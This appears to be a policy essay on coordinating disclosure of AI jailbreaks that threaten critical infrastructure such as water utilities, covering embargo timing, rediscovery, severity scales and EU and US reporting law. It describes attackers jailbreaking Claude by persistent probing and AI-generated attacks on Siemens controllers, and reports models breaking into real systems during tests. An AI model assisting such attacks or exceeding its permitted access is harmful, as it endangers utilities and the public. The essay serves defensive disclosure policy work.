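Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as doing most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data. The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and had shown no particular interest in control systems. While mapping that network, Claude found a server connected to industrial equipment, classified it as a valuable target and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

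Dragos concluded that the AI had made familiar methods much faster without adding new ways to attack industrial equipment. Its conclusion applies to models from early 2026, and newer models have since surpassed them.

A jailbreak played a part in this attack. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent and later refused some requests. An Anthropic representative said the attacker kept probing until the safeguards failed. The article describes the attacker's own efforts and mentions no published technique, so an embargo on researchers' findings would probably have made no difference.

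A larger campaign became public in August. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts drew on public information, known flaws and weak passwords. TechCentral.ie quotes Siemens as saying the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities.

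The agencies thought the attackers were mainly exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the type of device they targeted had also played a key role in attacks then under way on US water systems. In some towns the attackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The disruption was otherwise limited.

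The advisory doesn't name an AI model or mention a jailbreak. The attackers may not have needed one, because a request for code that reads data from a controller can look like ordinary engineering work. They may also have used an open-weight model with weak safeguards. Neither the Monterrey attack nor the Siemens campaign has a known link to a published jailbreak, but these are only two cases, and investigators often can't tell where an attacker got a prompt.

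Delay matters more if a jailbroken model would add a lot to what attackers can already do, and recent tests suggest that it could. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower scores reflect less ability or more refusals. In a test reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), Claude helped develop strategies for attacking controllers used by water utilities.

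Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out, but the right tools can reduce the difference. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving a digital substation, 21 of which required interacting with simulated live equipment. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, succeeded at 60.1% of the live tasks with general tools and 98.1% with tools made for substations. The attackers in the Siemens campaign also combined AI with an open-source library for communicating with the controllers.

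### Independent rediscovery

During an embargo, someone else may find the same flaw without seeing the original report. Security researchers call this independent rediscovery. If the second finder is hostile, the embargo keeps defenders from learning about a flaw that at least one attacker can already use.

AI has made rediscovery of software flaws more likely, partly because people who give similar models the same code may get the same answer. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list thread, Lang writes that Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports during the embargo period from independent groups that used language models. In the same thread, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day maximum embargo, describes processes "bursting at the seams". Coordinators with too many private reports will probably take longer over each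 one, giving other people more time to find the same flaws.

AI can also help attackers who start from a hint. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective. Even a vague warning can be such a clue. A notice that a water assistant can be made to give unsafe doses would help the utilities, but attackers would also learn from it what to have their own models look for.

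### Shorter deadlines and Red Hat's objection

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadlines the company sets for flaws it finds in other organizations' software. Starting with reports made on January 1, 2027, the deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45.

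Anthropic says the old period was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It says neither is still true, since models can help write fixes and it is seeing more rediscovery. It doesn't publish a rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is better than, say, 20 or 60.

Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines have an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. In those cases, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor, so a flaw in a water utility's controller might stay secret for longer than 30 days. Flaws under active attack keep a seven-day deadline. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models.

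Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, is shortening its disclosure deadline more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it gave users to install a patch. Attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Silvanovich thinks the extra secrecy gave users a false sense of security.

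The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also said a strict deadline might lead vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or to give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, though that benefit is declining.

Red Hat is more worried about how faster disclosure would affect the people who have to respond. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI finds and exploits flaws. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article on the same theme, explains that after a flaw is discovered, experts still have to confirm it, assess its real effects, develop a reliable fix and tell operators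 how to protect themselves.

This concern applies strongly to a plant, where a hurried fix can stop a pump. But it doesn't remove the problem Lang reports from inside the same company. Defenders may need 60 days to fix a flaw properly even if attackers can find it in 20.

### Are jailbreaks rediscovered faster?

People probably rediscover jailbreaks of public chatbots faster than software flaws, since anyone with an account can experiment. Jailbreakers also often build on techniques others have posted, so two people may well arrive at similar prompts. FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 showed that finding a jailbreak can be cheap.

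On the other hand, the developer of a hosted model can watch for repeated attempts and ban the account, which the maker of a downloadable program can't do. FAR.AI's searches also found no universal jailbreaks in the two best-defended models. Outsiders would find the on-site water assistant even harder to test because they can't reach it, unless the same jailbreak works on a public chatbot built on the same model.

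FAR.AI measured how hard it was to find any jailbreak, whereas a rediscovery rate measures how often people find the same one. The first may matter more to an attacker. If a model has dozens of working jailbreaks, keeping one secret protects hardly anyone, because the attacker can use another. An embargo is most useful when the model is well defended and the attacker has few alternatives.

Developers could estimate the rediscovery rate from duplicate submissions to their reporting programs, by recording how long after the first report each independent one arrived. The estimate would be imperfect because attackers don't report the jailbreaks they find.

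### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how rediscovery and repair times affect the choice between an embargo and immediate publication. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses three quantities:

- *u(t)* is the share of sites still exposed on day *t* under an embargo of *T* days.
- *u₀(t)* is the share still exposed on day *t* if the researcher publishes on day 0.
- *r* is the daily rate at which attackers rediscover the jailbreak.

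Under the model's assumptions, nobody leaks the jailbreak, attackers use it as soon as it is published, and each exposed site faces the same expected harm every day once attackers have it. Harm can therefore be measured in days of exposure per site.

1. If the researcher publishes on day 0, attackers have the jailbreak from the start. The harm is ∫₀^∞ *u₀(t)* d*t*.
2. Under an embargo, the probability that no attacker has rediscovered the jailbreak by day *t* is *e*^(−*rt*). The expected harm during the embargo is therefore ∫₀^*T* (1 − *e*^(−*rt*)) *u(t)* d*t*.
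3. After day *T*, every attacker has it, which adds ∫_*T*^∞ *u(t)* d*t*.
4. Adding the last two amounts gives the total harm under an embargo: ∫₀^∞ *u(t)* d*t* − ∫₀^*T* *e*^(−*rt*) *u(t)* d*t*.

The embargo does less harm than publication when:

∫₀^*T* *e*^(−*rt*) *u(t)* d*t* > ∫₀^∞ [*u(t)* − *u₀(t)*] d*t*

The left side is the benefit of secrecy, measured as the expected number of days when sites are exposed but attackers don't yet know how to exploit them. The right side is the harm of secrecy, measured as the extra days sites stay exposed because people respond later.

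For a hosted assistant, suppose the developer blocks the jailbreak on day 10 under an embargo of at least 10 days, or on day 5 if publicity forces it to hurry. For the on-site version, suppose the embargo lasts 45 days and each utility has controls in place 30 days after it learns of the jailbreak. The utilities might get a private warning on day 0, or they might learn of the jailbreak only when the embargo ends.

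| Case | Exposed until, with embargo | Exposed until, with publication | *r* | Benefit of secrecy (days) | Cost of secrecy (days) | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted | Day 10 | Day 5 | 0.01 | 9.5 | 5 | Embargo |
| 2. On-site, operators told on day 45 | Day 75 | Day 30 | 0.05 | 17.9 | 45 | Publication |
| 3. On-site, operators told privately on day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | 0.05 | 15.5 | 0 | Embargo |

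In the hosted case, the benefit is (1 − *e*^(−0.1)) / 0.01, or about 9.5 days. The embargo leaves about half a day of expected harm, compared with five days under publication. It is the better choice unless *r* exceeds about 0.16, which would give attackers an even chance of finding the jailbreak in a little over four days. The same calculation works for a jailbreak of a public chatbot that attackers could use against utilities, as long as the developer's fix ends the danger.

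If utilities hear nothing until day 45, publication leads to 30 days of harm, compared with about 57 under the embargo. A lower rediscovery rate can't make the embargo the better choice. Even if *r* were zero, both would lead to 30 days of harm, because the embargo would only postpone them.

Such an embargo could still be worthwhile if it produced a finished fix that utilities could install quickly. With *r* at 0.05, they would need to install it within about three days of publication instead of 30. With *r* at 0.01, they would have about 21 days. Control-system vendors count on faster installation when they hold back an advisory until the patch is ready, but this is hard to achieve when each plant has to test the patch.

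If utilities get a private warning on day 0, they can start work as early as they would after immediate publication. The embargo then reduces expected harm from 30 days to about 14.5. The restricted portal for industrial advisories was meant to give operators this kind of head start.

The model also helps explain the move to shorter deadlines. If every site stays exposed throughout the embargo and *r* is 0.05, a 30-day embargo provides 15.5 days of protection and a 90-day embargo provides 19.8. The extra two months add only about four days of protection, but they would add more than 33 if *r* were 0.01. Anthropic's change therefore makes sense if rediscovery has become common, and much less sense if it is still rare.

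In this model, a flaw's severity doesn't affect which choice is better, because doubling the harm doubles both sides of the comparison. This agrees with Silvanovich, who points out that severity doesn't change the chance that attackers will find a flaw and applies one deadline to all flaws. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws would make sense if attackers looked harder for those flaws or if vendors fixed them faster.

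### Leaks, slow notices and other variations

Suppose a leak to the public ends the embargo early, on day 7. Secrecy has still gained utilities 5.9 days, and they have lost none if they had already received a private warning. Without that warning, they have also lost seven days, so publishing at the start would have been slightly better.

Embargoed details sometimes leak. According to Red Hat, a leak about Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw, forced the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to disclose it before anyone had a patch. When an embargo leaks, Red Hat considers it broken and discloses the flaw immediately so that customers know about the risk.

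A leak that reaches only attackers is worse, because nobody warns the utilities. It has the same effect as faster rediscovery. If such leaks raised *r* from 0.05 to 0.10, the benefit of secrecy with early private warnings would fall from 15.5 days to 9.5, but early warning would still be better than publication as long as utilities acted on it equally fast.

Utilities may act more slowly on a private notice, which can sit unread, than on a news story about a jailbroken water assistant, which will get a manager's attention. Suppose they take 30 days to put controls in place after publication. With *r* at 0.05, the embargo remains the better choice as long as they take no more than about 48 days after a private notice. With *r* at 0.10, the limit is about 40 days. Even 30 days may be optimistic for a measure that a plant has to install, given how slowly owners patch industrial devices.

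The assumption about how attackers behave can matter just as much. If attackers needed more than five days to start using a published jailbreak, the developer in the hosted case would block it before it did any harm, and publication would become slightly better than the embargo. Such a delay seems unlikely for a prompt that anyone can copy. In the model, one rediscovery also does as much harm as publication to the whole world. In practice, a single attacker can reach only a limited number of plants, so the model probably understates the value of secrecy.

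Finally, a private notice may miss some utilities. Suppose it reaches a share *p* of them on day 0, and the rest find out on day 45. The embargo then does less harm than publication only if *p* is above about 64% when *r* is 0.05, or above 79% when *r* is 0.10. Reaching that many can be difficult even when researchers report a flaw privately. The researchers who found Copy Fail, another Linux flaw, told the Linux kernel's developers but, according to Red Hat, not the companies that supply Linux systems to customers.

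## Who must be told, and who judges severity?

Leaving an affected party out of a disclosure is even easier with a jailbreak than it was with Copy Fail. One prompt can work on several developers' models, each developer may supply many integrators, and each integrator may sell to many utilities that don't know which model the product they bought contains.

Suppose the jailbreak of the water assistant works on models from three developers. Each developer supplies 20 integrators, which make industrial products, and each integrator has 50 utilities as customers. These numbers are invented, but if the customers don't overlap, there are 3 developers, 60 integrators and 3,000 utilities to notify. A lone researcher could hardly contact them all, and the jailbreak would soon leak if 3,000 utilities knew about it.

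The recipients don't all need the same information, though. A developer needs the prompt to reproduce and block the jailbreak. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, the researcher's location, and how the researcher reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. An integrator needs to know which models are affected and enough about the method to test its own product. A utility needs to know only which product is affected and what to do about it, so the prompt could stay with a few dozen companies.

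### Two jailbreaks and seven companies

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already coordinated a case that involved most of the large AI developers. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked across chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight products and the other seven.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, for its chatbot Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25. The first five companies had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, while Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC doesn't explain the later dates. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't list Microsoft among the vendors it notified.

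Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the notice. DeepSeek called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though CERT/CC names it among the products on which that jailbreak worked. CERT/CC writes that various vendors made statements and changed their services, but does not name them. Readers could not have learned from this notice whether a particular model was still vulnerable.

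CERT/CC can evidently reach the big developers and hold them to a common publication date. But its notice lists chatbots and leaves out the industrial products built on the same models. A utility could have acted on the notice only if it knew whose model its assistant used.

### One testing failure, four announcements

One case gives some idea of what happens when companies with a shared problem don't have a coordinator. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests involving Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. This was a testing failure rather than a jailbreak, since nobody was trying to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, while the models' instructions described a simulation.

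*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. The four companies then disclosed their incidents separately over about seven weeks. Google was the last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

For much of that time, the public heard about what looked like unrelated breakouts. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, connected three of the companies to Irregular in August, but Irregular confirmed only in September that all four had the same issue. Constantin argues that because the cause was one badly configured test environment, the events raise questions about how the laboratories manage a supplier rather than about the models.

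The companies may have had reasons to publish at different times, such as checking their own records or contacting the owners of the affected systems. Even so, a coordinator could have issued a short joint notice in early August that named the common cause and left the details for later.

Staggered announcements would do more damage with a transferable jailbreak than with Irregular's test environment, which outsiders couldn't exploit from news reports. If one developer announced a jailbreak seven weeks before another had fixed it, attackers would have good reason to try it on the second developer's model.

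### What a coordinator would need

A coordinator for jailbreaks in infrastructure would need at least three things, and only some of them exist:

- **An inventory of the models inside industrial products.** There doesn't seem to be one. A developer knows who pays for its hosted model but not necessarily who buys its customers' products, and it can't trace everyone who downloads an open-weight model.
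- **Contacts at each level.** These exist in pieces. CERT/CC has contacts at AI developers, integrators know their own customers, and sector information-sharing centers such as WaterISAC know their member utilities.
- **A secure channel.** Vendors and researchers can already use VINCE, the platform on which coordinators handle ordinary flaws. The link to utilities is weaker, because it is unclear whether CISA still sends early advisories through its restricted portal.

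The inventory could be divided among integrators, since a single list would be very useful to attackers. Each integrator could record the model and version in every product it sells and agree by contract to pass warnings on. A coordinator could then notify the developers and ask them to alert their integrators, who would alert the utilities. If one company failed to pass on a warning, everyone below it in the chain would miss it, so the coordinator would also need a way to send a general warning directly to utilities.

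Four kinds of organization could take on some of this work:

| Candidate | Whom it can reach | Relevant experience | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | AI developers and software vendors | Coordinated two jailbreaks across seven companies in 2025 | Cannot make vendors reply, and may not know the integrators |
| CISA | Makers of control systems, government bodies, utilities | Runs the main US process for industrial flaws and sponsors CERT/CC's notices | Short of staff |
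| Sector information-sharing centers | Member utilities | Pass on warnings in language operators understand | Miss non-members and have few ties to AI developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member developers | Members have an agreement to share information | Has no evident route to integrators or utilities |

CISA has the widest reach, but it may not have enough staff. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that the agency was also finishing a major regulation and setting up a new structure for working with industry. CISA's reporting form is another obstacle. According to Longpre and colleagues, it covers security incidents, requires 18 to 20 fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports, while CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, requires 13 fields and allows anonymous reports. CERT/CC's form would be much better suited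 to a contractor who found a jailbreak at work before anyone had used it.

The sector centers depend partly on companies feeling safe to share what they know. In *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, Geller (2026) reported in November that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to extend the federal information-sharing law for another ten years. Without a lasting law, some companies' lawyers may well advise them to share less.

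The Frontier Model Forum could be the quickest way to pass a prompt from one developer to another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Forum's agreement might help change this. But a developer has a commercial reason to keep quiet about its own weaknesses or a competitor's, so a body run by developers would be a poor choice to decide when the public finds out.

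CERT/CC looks like the best lead coordinator for developers and integrators because it already has a publication deadline and has done this kind of work. CISA and the sector centers would pass warnings to utilities. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose might eventually do the job better, but nobody has built it.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

A coordinator also has to decide which reports to handle first. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with industry partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

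The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Two of the axes measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | The water-assistant jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond the hacking tools already available? | Probably zero |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | Narrow, though it works at every plant with the product |
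| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turn the method into a working attack? | Little effort for someone who can already use the assistant |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? | Low while the researcher keeps it secret, high after publication |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. This rule makes sense for a general chatbot, because a jailbreak that only gets the model to repeat what any scanning tool would find doesn't help attackers, however easy it is to use.

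Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The rule works badly for the water assistant. Anthropic defines capability gain by how much the output helps with offensive hacking, and recommending an unsafe chlorine dose doesn't teach anyone to break into a computer. The jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 even if following the advice could make a town ill. An assessor might object that the jailbreak gives an attacker a new way to influence a treatment plant without understanding its controllers, but that kind of gain is hard to fit into Anthropic's definition.

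The draft lets assessors raise a score, but never lower it, if they think the method underestimates the real-world risk or if no fix is likely soon. Both reasons apply to frozen copies of the assistant, but it isn't clear whether an assessor can raise a score after a zero has ended the process. Anthropic wrote the scale for cyber jailbreaks, so it would be unfair to fault it for not covering water chemistry. The danger is that a coordinator might adopt the scale for infrastructure because no other is available.

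For case (b), where an attacker uses a general model against a utility, the scale suits the problem much better. A jailbreak that let a model write reliable attacks on many kinds of controller would score highly for capability gain and breadth. However, the discoverability score depends partly on the disclosure decision, since a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero and a public method gets the maximum. A coordinator using the scale to choose between secrecy and publication should probably score the jailbreak as though it were already public, because keeping it secret would otherwise lower its score and weaken the case for secrecy.

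### CVSS and its errors

Ordinary software flaws usually get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CISA gave the worst ISaGRAF flaw a 9.1. The base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how badly it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems.

The water assistant jailbreak would probably score above zero under CVSS, because it makes the product's output untrustworthy, which is a loss of integrity. But a false chlorine dose and a false billing figure could receive the same base score. The newest version, CVSS 4.0, lets an assessor record a danger to people, but separately from the base score shown in most notices.

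CVSS scores are also often wrong. Dragos (2026) found that 25% of the flaws from ICS-CERT and the US government's National Vulnerability Database had incorrect scores in 2025. Dragos doesn't explain in its announcement how it checked the scores or whether the incorrect ones were mostly too high or too low. It also sells its own assessments, so it has a reason to find fault with free ones. Still, if experienced assessors using an established system make mistakes that often, a new scale for jailbreaks is unlikely to be more accurate at first.

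Dragos sorted industrial flaws into three groups, "Now", "Next" and "Never", and put only 2% in "Now". A rough scale like this may serve utilities better than a precise-looking number, because an operator can act on "switch it off today" without having to work out what a "6.8" requires.

### What a scale for infrastructure would add

A severity scale for jailbreaks in infrastructure would need to cover several factors that Anthropic's draft leaves out: what could physically happen if staff or equipment acted on the model's output, whether the model controls equipment or only advises people, whether anything independent of the model would stop a dangerous action, and how long the affected sites would take to put a control in place.

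The answers can differ greatly between two plants with the same product. A jailbreak might deserve a "Next" at a plant where an operator reviews every recommendation and the chlorine pump has a hard limit, but a "Now" at one where the assistant sets the pump itself and there is no limit. A coordinator can't inspect every site, so it would have to publish a rating for the worst plausible installation and the conditions under which an operator could safely lower it.

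No single party could answer all these questions. The developer can judge whether the jailbreak works on other models and whether it helps with hacking. The integrator knows what the product can read and control. Only the plant's engineers know whether their limits would catch an unsafe dose. Each also has some stake in the answer. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC suggests that a developer can easily decide a report isn't about a real vulnerability, and an integrator that expects to lose sales is tempted to do the same.

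The coordinator could start from the highest rating that the evidence makes plausible, then lower it when somebody supplies proof, such as a test with the hard limit in place. This would cause some false alarms, which would do little harm when the plant can run without the assistant. But if the system controls the whole treatment process, a needless shutdown could itself be dangerous, so the coordinator should talk to operators before recommending one.

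### Reporting duties in the European Union

The law already partly determines who must be told, mostly for flaws that somebody has exploited. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, but most of its obligations start on December 11, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

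Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national response team, which shares it with the teams in other countries where the product is on sale.

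A jailbreak that only a researcher has used almost certainly doesn't trigger the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), that duty requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. Sorena, a compliance company, cites official guidance that exempts flaws found in good-faith testing when there is no such evidence. The test for a severe incident is somewhat broader, because it includes events capable of harming a product's ability to protect important functions. But a researcher's experiment on a test copy probably isn't an incident at all. The integrator could still report the jailbreak voluntarily.

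If an attacker used the jailbreak, the integrator would probably have to report it, though it could argue that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability in the Act's sense. The on-site assistant is clearly a software product. Whether the Act covers the hosted one is less certain, because it covers remote processing only as part of a product. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting deadline, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. An integrator could therefore still have to report attacks on copies it had stopped updating. It would also have to inform affected users, here the utilities.

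The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) also sets out when a response team may hold back a report. The team that first receives a notification can delay sending it to other countries if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, restrictions on handling wouldn't be enough, and one of several conditions applies. One condition is that the information alone would let somebody build an attack, particularly somebody with limited skills. A working jailbreak prompt fits this description well.

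Another condition is that the team can share enough for others to protect themselves without sharing everything. The team must send the full notification once a fix or user guidance is available. For the water assistant, national teams could immediately receive the product's name and advice to switch it off, but receive the prompt only later. This rule governs sharing between governments, but a coordinator could apply the same approach to utilities.

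### The pending rule in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires the organization that suffers an incident, not the manufacturer, to report it. The law isn't yet in effect. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

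The final text of CISA's incident reporting rule isn't public, and according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, nobody outside government knows how far CISA changed its proposal. Under the 2024 version, a utility covered by the rule would have 72 hours to report a "substantial" incident, meaning one that causes a listed kind of harm, such as a serious effect on the safety of operational systems. An incident that puts an organization at imminent risk but causes no such harm doesn't qualify, and neither do failed attempts to gain access (CISA, 2024).

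The two laws would therefore treat the same jailbreak differently as events unfold. The table applies only if the integrator sells the assistant in the EU, the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under EU law, and the final US rule resembles the proposal and covers the utility.

| What has happened | Must the integrator report under EU law? | Must the utility report under the proposed US rule? |
|---|---|---|
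| A researcher finds the jailbreak and nobody misuses it | No | No |
| An attacker uses it, but staff reject the bad advice | Probably, if there is reliable evidence | Probably not, because it caused no harm |
| An attacker uses it and the plant doses the water unsafely | Probably | Probably, because it affected the safety of operations |

Neither law requires anyone to report the jailbreak before an attack, when a warning could do the most good. Even after an attack, the laws' reporting duties wouldn't by themselves get a warning to other integrators that use the same model.

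An American utility that learns of the jailbreak can still tell CISA voluntarily. Mascellino notes that a federal program for protected infrastructure information can shield such reports from disclosure. That might reassure a utility worried about bad publicity, but CISA would need the integrator's customer list to warn the other plants.
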